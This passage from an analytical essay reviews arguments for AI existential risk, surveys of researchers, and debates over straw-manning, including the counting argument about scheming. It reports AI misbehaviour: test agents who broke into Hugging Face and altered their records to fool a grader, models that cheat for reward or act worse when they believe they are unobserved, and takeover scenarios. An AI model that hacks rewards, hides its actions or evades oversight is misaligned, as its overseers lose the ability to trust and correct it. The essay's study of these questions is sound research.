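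The weak point is the word "some". Amodei says that misalignment has a "measurable probability", but he gives no measurement. If one AI in a million went badly wrong, his country would have 50 dangerous citizens and nearly 50 million others who might stop them. Amodei replies that attackers may have the advantage with some technologies, and that companies train their AIs in similar ways, so a fault could affect very many of them at once. These replies are reasonable, but they make the conclusion depend on facts about weapons and training that he doesn't establish.

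Amodei says clearly where he differs from Yudkowsky, though he doesn't name him here. He denies that catastrophe is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and thinks our odds are good if we act carefully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei's essay doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. That seems partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have many odd preferences, so attacking the idea of a single narrow goal doesn't address much of what they say. But they do think disaster is nearly certain, which is the claim Amodei most wants to deny.

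### OpenAI: a limit and one sentence of reasoning

In OpenAI's much shorter *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

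Altman and Brockman's reason for having limits is that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This worry differs from most versions of the risk case, which start from misalignment, and they don't explain it. We would expect a perfectly aligned AI to stop when we asked it to. Perhaps they mean that people would approve plans they couldn't check, like a patient signing a consent form in a foreign language. But that is my explanation, and anyone who attacked it would be in the same position as the *Noema* critics.

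An earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports one premise of the case, about the speed of AI progress. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki argued that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace work on monitoring and safety. His argument doesn't cover what goals the resulting systems would have.

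Altman and Brockman give no probability of losing control of AI. They agree with Yudkowsky that nobody should build a superintelligence that humans can't control. But they want companies to keep building smarter AI up to each limit, while he wants a treaty to stop them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio signed the one-sentence statement in 2023. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts write with the backing of over 30 countries and whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report's purpose is to summarize the evidence for governments whose advisers disagree, and Bengio has not used it to argue the risk case, despite his strong opinions.

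Loss of control is one of many risks the report covers. It uses the term to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This would require systems that can escape human oversight and do so, and the authors review the evidence on both. They found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. They also found that models had become more likely to recognize when they were being tested, which makes safety test results harder to trust.

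The authors defend neither the premise that AI will become capable enough nor the premise that it will be misaligned. They report that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others think it likely, and they give no probability of their own. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is therefore one opinion at the end of that range.

Critics can use the report to check a claim about what AI systems could do in early 2026. They can't refute the risk case by refuting the report, because the report never asserts that case's conclusion. Citing the report as proof that 30 governments believe in AI takeover would be just as wrong.

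### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking only for himself.

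Christiano gives his reasons in a transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that training rewards AIs for high scores, so they learn to want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the AIs sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He expects AI to start automating AI research, which could soon produce billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything.

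Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The AI agents found a way to communicate, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the answers. Afterwards they altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. He thinks the incident went nearly as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

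The agents' behavior is strong evidence that AIs will break rules and hide it to get a good score, as Shah predicted when he said they would learn to grab short-term rewards. It is much weaker evidence for the claim Thorstad disputes, that AIs would permanently disempower humanity. To support that claim, Christiano needs an argument like Cotra's, that taking control would earn an AI an even better score.

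The lectures are now a written source, but they don't show how he gets from these arguments to the conclusion that the risk is "high". He said no quantitative model exists and any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating to about two-thirds, up from 50%. If such a loss of control required that acceleration and nothing else had changed, his three-year estimate would rise from 15% to 20%. That is a terrible risk, but many people who hear "high" will imagine something well above 20%.

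Wiblin's introduction to the transcript makes Christiano's estimate sound higher than it was. Christiano compared the risk to a coin flip only if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he said that they wouldn't. Wiblin first includes a similar condition, but then talks about driving the risk "down from 50%". A critic who takes the introduction as Christiano's view will attack an estimate that Christiano expects to be too high.

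His emphasis has also changed since 2022, when he criticized Yudkowsky for overstating the case, so anyone who cites his 27 old disagreements as the moderate alternative should now read the lectures too. He still doesn't go as far as Yudkowsky, because he considers it only reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover and calls the existing safety methods promising but partial.

### Should critics treat company writing as authoritative?

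The best reason to take company documents seriously is that companies can run experiments that outsiders can't. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Bostrom could only imagine an AI that behaves well because it is being tested. The experiment shows that good test results can overstate how safe a model is, though it doesn't show that the model was planning anything.

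Outsiders often can't check such evidence. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information, and said that three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic but couldn't publish their results.

Companies also influence government policy. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York, and both passed. A critic who wants to change policy may therefore need to answer Amodei, even if Carlsmith's argument is more careful.

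Critics usually object that companies profit from talking about danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the 2023 statement was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden small competitors much more than Anthropic. But frightening claims can also hurt a company by inviting bans and scaring off customers. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". That warning is still weak evidence of how likely the company thinks disaster is, because a prospectus is supposed to list whatever might go wrong.

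I think the more serious problem is that a company's leaders can state only some conclusions without undermining their own work. They would have no excuse for building the technology if they said the risk was 90%, and couldn't justify spending so much on safety if they said it was zero. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good choices can make the risks very small, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei may be right, but we would expect the head of an AI company to write the same thing if he were wrong.

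Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a real competitive cost. This suggests that its leaders believe what they wrote about safety, though they may still misjudge the risk.

Company positions also change quickly. In *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than lose control. Amodei's proposals became stricter three times in 2026:

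| Month | Essay | What Amodei wanted |
|---|---|---|
| January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Transparency laws, and stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared |
| June | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mandatory outside testing, and a government agency able to block models |
| September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Slower progress, and outside evaluators working permanently inside companies |
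| November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Risk assessments before training, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor |

These changes are partly to his credit, because he had said in January that the rules should depend on the evidence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September essay cited the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

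Companies don't always update their older documents to match their current positions. In August 2026 Anthropic's website still carried *Core views*, with its original date and the assurance that the systems available "today" posed no imminent concern. A critic who quoted that line as the company's current position would have been more than three years out of date.

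## Which texts do AI researchers know and find convincing?

The largest surveys of AI researchers haven't covered which statements of the risk case they have read. Smaller studies give some idea of which introductions they like and which basic ideas they recognize. Machine-learning researchers seem to prefer technical writing by their colleagues to the philosophical texts that set out the case most fully, and many barely know terms such as "instrumental convergence". People who already work on AI safety have different tastes. Two of their recent reading lists include Carlsmith but leave out both *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's list of lethalities.

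### Eight readings and 28 researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported work on AI safety, ran a small pilot study of introductory materials. They picked machine-learning researchers at random from the authors of papers at three big conferences in 2021, and had about 28 of them read or watch eight short pieces. One was a talk by Gates, Gates's *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022). The researchers scored each piece from 1 to 7 on three questions: how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. The combined scores gave roughly this order:

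| Place | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (the introduction and first three posts) |
| 2–3 | Gates's talk; Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* |
| 4–5 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*; Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (a talk) |
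| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (the first 37 minutes of a talk) |

Steinhardt came first on all three questions. Carlsmith came last on two and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. In their comments, the researchers often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. They also objected to the focus on existential risk and fear, and wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

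Gates and Burns thought highly of the three lowest-ranked pieces and had heard that effective altruists liked them too. They concluded that materials popular among effective altruists may not work well for machine-learning researchers.

The ranking is weak evidence about the texts that critics usually quote. The researchers watched part of a talk by Carlsmith rather than reading his report, and the piece they read by Cotra was an essay for beginners, not *Without specific countermeasures*. They also went through the readings in a fixed order, so earlier pieces could have raised or lowered their opinion of later ones. One commenter suspected that the authors' status explained many of the complaints, and suggested repeating the study with the names swapped.

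Several people who discussed the results online raised the more basic objection that the winning text hardly argues that AI is an existential risk. Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk in the posts that the researchers read, and barely mentions alignment. It is easier to agree with an author who hasn't said anything controversial. A critic who chose Steinhardt's posts because AI researchers like them would find very little to refute.

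Gates's talk is a partial exception, because it is explicitly about risks from advanced AI and still did well. One possible reason is that Gates was running the study and hadn't yet paid the participants, though Gates doubted that this made much difference, since the participants seemed happy to criticize. Another possible reason is that the talk reports what researchers like them think, so it addresses their objections.

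### How many researchers know the arguments?

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to major conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates gave the researchers two arguments, each in one sentence. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to keep people from shutting them off or limiting them. The researchers disagreed about both. Those who rejected the first argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Those who rejected the second tended to say that designers wouldn't create such incentives, or that people would be watching the systems.

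Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reply to the point about testing, but a one-sentence version of the argument is too short to include it. The interviews therefore show how researchers responded to the bare claims, but not how many would have rejected a full text.

Gates's interviews are also dated, since they ended months before the release of ChatGPT. About 22% of the researchers thought that humanity would never build AGI, most commonly because they couldn't see the progress at the time leading to it, and that reason is much less convincing now.

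A later survey measured knowledge of the basic ideas more directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four terms from the safety literature:

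| Term | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

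Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning, so some of the gap may just reflect how specialized researchers are.

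Field found that people who knew the safety terms better were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risk. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from real disagreement.

The data are too weak to support that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). Familiarity with the alignment problem was barely related to any of the main beliefs. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample, who knew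 the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, could account for much of the correlation on their own.

Some respondents also seem to have been both concerned and skeptical. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements.

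A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression of how worried researchers are. It analyzed responses from 4,260 AI researchers, about 4% of those invited, who were asked which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The researcher who did most of the sorting of answers acknowledges in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Even combined, though, the two categories closest to the risk case cover at most 7% of the answers.

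Some of the other 93% may still accept the risk case. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for a probability, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Someone can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike such probability questions because the questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide researchers' uncertainty. But their own question records only each person's top concern. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, so the results don't cover researchers' reactions to anything since.

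### Do the texts change anyone's mind?

Gates and Burns didn't ask whether the readings had changed the researchers' views, which several commenters considered the more important question. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short readings and asking about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is coming soon. The fourth was a *Wired* article that avoided the subject of existential risk.

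Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed anything but a large effect. Respondents found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four. It had finished in the middle of the 2022 ranking, ahead of Cotra and Carlsmith, so this audience may accept a short warning from a well-known AI researcher more easily than a long philosophical argument.

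Conversation may persuade researchers better than reading, because an interviewer can respond to a person's actual objection, whereas an author has to guess it. When Gates contacted the interviewees again after five or six months, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are self-reported, though, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs isn't necessarily agreement.

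The closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is a poll taken at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience before and after Soares gave a talk about the book and Kestin raised counterarguments in a discussion with him. They asked how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment is if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

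Ten people are too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing, and the poll didn't establish that they were experts in AI. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was very worried before it started. Soares co-wrote the book and the study. The result is modest evidence that the argument persuades interested newcomers when its author presents it in person.

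### What do people in AI safety read?

Safety experts know the classic texts better than other AI researchers do, but many have doubts about these texts. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of these experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments, especially those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in the "sequences", a long series of blog posts by Yudkowsky. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, said that an AI might seek power because it had learned to do so from people, not because of instrumental convergence. If so, refuting Bostrom's reasoning would not address Bernardi's worry.

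Seven of the 17 accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns against assuming that the rest disagreed, because not every subject came up in every interview. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters because so many of the complaints were about MIRI's arguments.

McLean did the interviews partly because many ideas in the field "are not written down anywhere" and exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. Bensinger had run into the same problem when Chalmers asked for sources. A critic could answer every published text and still miss the reasons some researchers find most persuasive.

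Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is still ahead in the academic literature. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a database for every document that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk, and found 3,437. They report that Bostrom's book has more citations than the field's other most prominent works, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". Age can't be the whole explanation, since the 2002 paper is 12 years older than the book.

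But people also cite a book to attack it, as Müller and Cannon did. Jehn and colleagues studied published research, while much of the debate about the risk case has taken place on forums. They collected their data in July 2024, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

Reading lists are a better guide to what people in AI safety currently recommend. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) calls Carlsmith's report "one of the central papers" making the case. The list also includes *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper arguing that people could lose control slowly, without any AI scheming against them. 80,000 Hours leaves out both *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's list of lethalities.

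Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which the organization used for a fellowship, devotes a week to takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, *AI 2027* and Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, with Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* as optional reading. Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's list and the 2025 book are missing from that week. The compiler chose ideas that Redwood's staff regularly use and didn't try to be comprehensive, so the omissions reflect Redwood's own work more than the whole field. Still, Redwood's specialists give new colleagues texts by Carlsmith and Cotra, who ranked last with machine-learning researchers in 2022.

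Courses for beginners vary more. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of MAIA, a student group at MIT, is organized by topic, with sessions on threat models, deception and governance. Lens Academy built an introductory course around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A participant wrote in *Reflections on Lens Academy* that sharing one book made the discussions much better. The academy's founder replied that the book "isn't perfect" but makes a relatively compelling case for beginners, and that the course would probably add other resources.

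## When does the choice of source make a criticism a straw man?

Redwood Research and Lens Academy introduce people to the case for AI risk through different texts, so whichever text a critic answers, somebody can object that the real argument is elsewhere. That objection is sometimes fair, but it can also be just a way to keep the argument from ever being refuted. Philosophers who study everyday argument have drawn distinctions that help tell these cases apart.

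### Misdescribing, selecting and inventing an opponent

A *straw man* is a misdescription of an opponent's argument that makes it easier to refute. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified another form, in which the critic may describe the argument accurately. Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that such a critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is in general.

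Aikin and John Casey call this second form a *weak man*. They add the *hollow man*, a silly position that the critic invents and attributes to vaguely described opponents, often with the words "some say". *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives everyday examples of the first two. In the straw man example, someone suggests amending the way a philosophy association runs its job interviews, and a colleague replies that abandoning the system would be a mistake. In the weak man example, a supporter of local food gives several reasons for buying it, and a critic shows that one of them, the saving in fuel, amounts to very little, then dismisses the whole movement. This is a weak man even if the critic is right about the fuel.

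Critics who accuse Yudkowsky of demanding perfectly aligned AI are attacking a straw man, because he asks for much less in his list of lethalities. Critics writing in *Noema* came close to attacking a hollow man when they disputed an argument from competition between species without naming anyone who makes it.

Choosing a weak source isn't a fault in itself. In Aikin and Casey's account, a weak man has three steps: the critic selects the weakest of an opponent's arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a conclusion about the opponent's whole case. The first two steps can be useful, because bad arguments sometimes have many believers and take up time better spent on stronger ones. The third step is a fault if the critic hasn't also examined the opponent's other arguments.

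It also matters how many people hold the weak view. The forum post *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes a scale by the economist Bryan Caplan, which runs from criticizing a group for a foolish position that none of its members hold to criticizing it for one that most of them hold. Refuting a view that most proponents hold is worthwhile even if a few have better arguments, since most of them would then have to change their minds. But we learn more from such a refutation about the proponents than about AI, because the danger depends on whether any of the arguments is sound, including the ones that hardly anybody has read.

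Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that an audience can detect these faults only if it already knows the correct description. This is a particular problem for the risk case, which has no canonical statement that a reader could check, so the reader has to trust either the critic or the person complaining about the critic.

### When defenders keep changing the text

The opposite fault, which Aikin and Casey call the *iron man*, is to replace a bad argument with a better one and present the better one as what the speaker meant. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer knew that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts had been larger than his tax increases. This claim was much more defensible, but it wasn't Cantor's, and it made the interviewer look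 ignorant when she had been right.

A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's position that a critic can construct. It does no harm as long as its author presents it as new, but it becomes an iron man when somebody uses it to argue that earlier critics missed the point.

Proponents of the risk case can get the same effect by pointing to another text. If a critic answers Bostrom's book, proponents can say that the field has moved on to Carlsmith. If the critic answers Carlsmith, they can say that his estimate was too low to represent people who are worried. If the critic answers Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they can recommend its online supplement, or the old blog posts where Collier looked for the real argument. Each of these replies may be true, but together they would mean that no criticism ever counts.

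Usually the different replies come from different people, and then nobody has dodged the criticism. Greenblatt isn't responsible for what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. A proponent is at fault for using a text to persuade people and then disowning it only when someone criticizes it. One sign of this is that the proponent answers every objection with "you've misunderstood" and never concedes anything. Yudkowsky did concede something when he told readers to ignore what he wrote before 2002, so a critic of that work can at least count it as a view he gave up.

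A critic who has to guess at the premises of a vague text will sometimes guess wrong, and the author is then partly to blame. Barnett and colleagues complained that replying to the 2025 book was "inherently difficult" because it doesn't lay out its premises cleanly.

### What had MIRI said about human values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was evidence against a claim that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger used to make. The post started a long debate about what the older texts on existential risk from AI meant.

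Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called the *value identification problem*. Solving it requires a way to find out how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could judge it. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress toward this, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said.

Barnett distinguished this from having an AI that merely understands human values, since such an AI might lie about them or say nothing. He also distinguished it from getting an AI to *care* about human values, which he didn't claim GPT-4 did. He argued that MIRI had considered it hard both to specify values and to get an AI to care about them. Since specifying them now looked easier, he concluded that MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic.

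Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. He said anyone who had concluded otherwise from "clever textual close reading" had made a mistake and should start again.

Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. His post states that people who accuse MIRI of expecting an AI that couldn't understand human values are attacking a straw man, so Yudkowsky's opening complaint misdescribed him. Barnett guessed that Yudkowsky was really replying to everyone who had made the cruder argument to him over the years.

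The most famous of the old texts is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, you wish for your mother to be further from the center of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. Yudkowsky comments, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." Barnett took the essay to be about how hard it is to put everything you want into a request. Yudkowsky said that the complexity also matters because getting *anything* into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and this unreliability is more dangerous when what you have to get in is complicated.

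Both readings fit that essay. The argument also turned on MIRI's technical agenda, a paper and a talk by Soares, and an essay by Bensinger about a genie that "knows but doesn't care". They support both sides too:

| Text | Knowing is different from caring | Specifying what we want is hard |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's technical agenda | It is "not sufficient" to build a system that can work out the intended goals | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible" |
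| Soares's paper on value learning | A machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" | Extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task" |
| Soares's 2017 talk | The part that pursues the objective has to be "correctly hooked up" to it | A magic broom floods a room because Mickey Mouse left things out of its objective |
| Bensinger's essay | A superintelligence will come to understand our values but keep the goal it started with | Programmers have to write that goal without fully understanding human values |

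The left column shows that MIRI's writers distinguished knowing from caring, as Barnett agreed. The right column supports his claim that they also treated specification as a real difficulty. In the talk, Soares called the broom a "pretty realistic" picture of AI, and the first problem he identified was that its objective left out things Mickey cared about. The texts don't support the stronger claim that caring was the only part MIRI found hard. Soares later wrote that he had long considered the "lion's share" of the problem to be pointing an AI at anything at all, which implies that choosing what to point it at was a smaller part of the problem.

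But one passage in the agenda weakens Barnett's inference from GPT-4. It says that nobody could plausibly program a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, but that a system can learn to recognize them from examples, and it suggests that AI could learn values in a similar way. GPT-4 did learn from examples, so its common sense supports the method MIRI recommended, and counts against MIRI only to the extent that MIRI expected the learning itself to be difficult.

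The commenters also disagreed about what GPT-4 had made easier. One summarized Barnett as proposing that a programmer could now specify human values with a very short instruction, such as "call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Another commenter objected that you could always have told an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve part of the alignment problem. The replies were that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context to judge its plans, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share all of the AI's knowledge. This answers the phone comparison, but the AI would still have to want to follow the language model's advice.

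The best criticism of the old texts may be about timing, which neither Yudkowsky's first reply nor the table covers. A commenter told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed he had expected a *superintelligence* to understand us. The dispute was over what AIs would understand before they became superintelligent. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." If that were true, AI would understand our instructions only when it was nearly too late to use that understanding for safety. The remark turned out to be badly wrong. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early, and he called this an update to some of their models.

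One MIRI sympathizer replied in the thread that the way AI had developed was bad news overall. Deep learning, the method behind GPT-4, produces systems that nobody can read, and the commenter thought this far outweighed the small benefit of AIs that think partly in English. Barnett's evidence could therefore be sound without making MIRI more optimistic on balance.

Barnett reasonably used old texts because his claim was about what people used to think. He wrote that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than its old ones. Someone who cited his post to refute the 2025 book would be attacking a weak man. Barnett was also partly responsible for the confusion, because he began with what he called a "very rough caricature" of the discussion, in which critics say that MIRI found it hard to get an AI to understand common sense. A year later, he said he had been too careless with his language.

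His later restatement is much easier to assess, because it doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky privately believed in 2008 and a reader can check it against the broom. He wrote that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected us to give an AI a specific goal, which it would pursue rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually don't behave like that.

### Whose counting argument did Belrose and Pope refute?

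In February 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). Despite its sweeping title, most of the essay criticizes one pattern of reasoning used to argue that AIs will scheme. Its main example comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well until it can get away with something else. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

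Belrose and Pope answered with a parody. Suppose a test has ten questions with ten possible answers each, and a student has learned the answers to five. There are 100,000 (10^5) ways to answer the other five, and only one is entirely right. By the logic of counting, the student will almost certainly get some wrong. But a student who has learned the rule behind the answers will get them all right.

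AI systems often learn the rule behind their training examples. Belrose and Pope cite a network that learned to add after training on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and give any answers to the rest has more than 430 million digits, and in nearly all of them the network can't add. Belrose and Pope concluded that you can't infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities, because training doesn't pick among them at random. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

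Evan Hubinger, one of the best-known proponents of the worry about scheming, told critics of the counting argument that some people did make the simple version they had refuted, but "you're definitely not rebutting my position." The critics had counted every possible pattern of answers once. Hubinger thought they should have counted the programs that could produce each pattern.

This changes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has room for a program of 1,000 bits. The rule for addition takes up 100 bits and the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs add correctly. Memorizing the training answers takes up 600 bits, so only 2^400 programs do that. Counted this way, learning the rule is overwhelmingly more likely. The parody therefore doesn't work against Hubinger's version, which correctly predicts that networks can add.

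It is less clear that Hubinger's version predicts scheming. That depends on whether a schemer can have a shorter program than an honest AI, or whether training can produce schemers in more ways, and nobody knows how to work out either for a real network. Hubinger said he had no airtight argument and that several of his assumptions could well be wrong. He defended only the basic style of reasoning.

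Defenders of Belrose and Pope argued that the two had not misread Hubinger. They pointed to a talk in which he says he will do "a counting argument", which is "just asking, how many models are in each model class?" He compares three kinds of well-behaved AI to religious figures. Christ wants what God wants because he is made the same way, and there is essentially only one of him. Martin Luther looks up what God wants in the Bible, and there are several versions of him because there are several equivalent Bibles. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, obeys because he fears punishment. He could therefore care about anything, so there are a huge number of Pascals.

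A critic pointed out that "only one Christ" makes no sense if you are counting programs, because many different programs behave in exactly the same way. Hubinger replied that he was giving a talk and explaining the idea at a very high level. One commenter who insisted that Hubinger had always meant programs conceded that the argument's actual wording wasn't very solid. Another researcher, who had worked on the subject for years and discussed the essay's ideas with dozens of people, had never heard the version Hubinger gave in the comments.

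Hubinger knows best what he meant, and the talk's use of "bits" fits his explanation. But Belrose and Pope could hardly have answered an argument that he spelled out only after they published. Their reading of the simple argument was reasonable, and his reply made the case stronger and clearer. By Aikin and Casey's standard, it would be unfair to use his improved version to show that they had attacked a straw man.

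Carlsmith has stronger grounds for complaint. Belrose and Pope accurately quote his statement of the argument about "more" schemers, but a commenter noted that he was explaining this argument, not endorsing it, and that he warns against treating all the possibilities as equally likely. Carlsmith finds what he calls the "hazy" argument more persuasive. It says that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training will avoid it.

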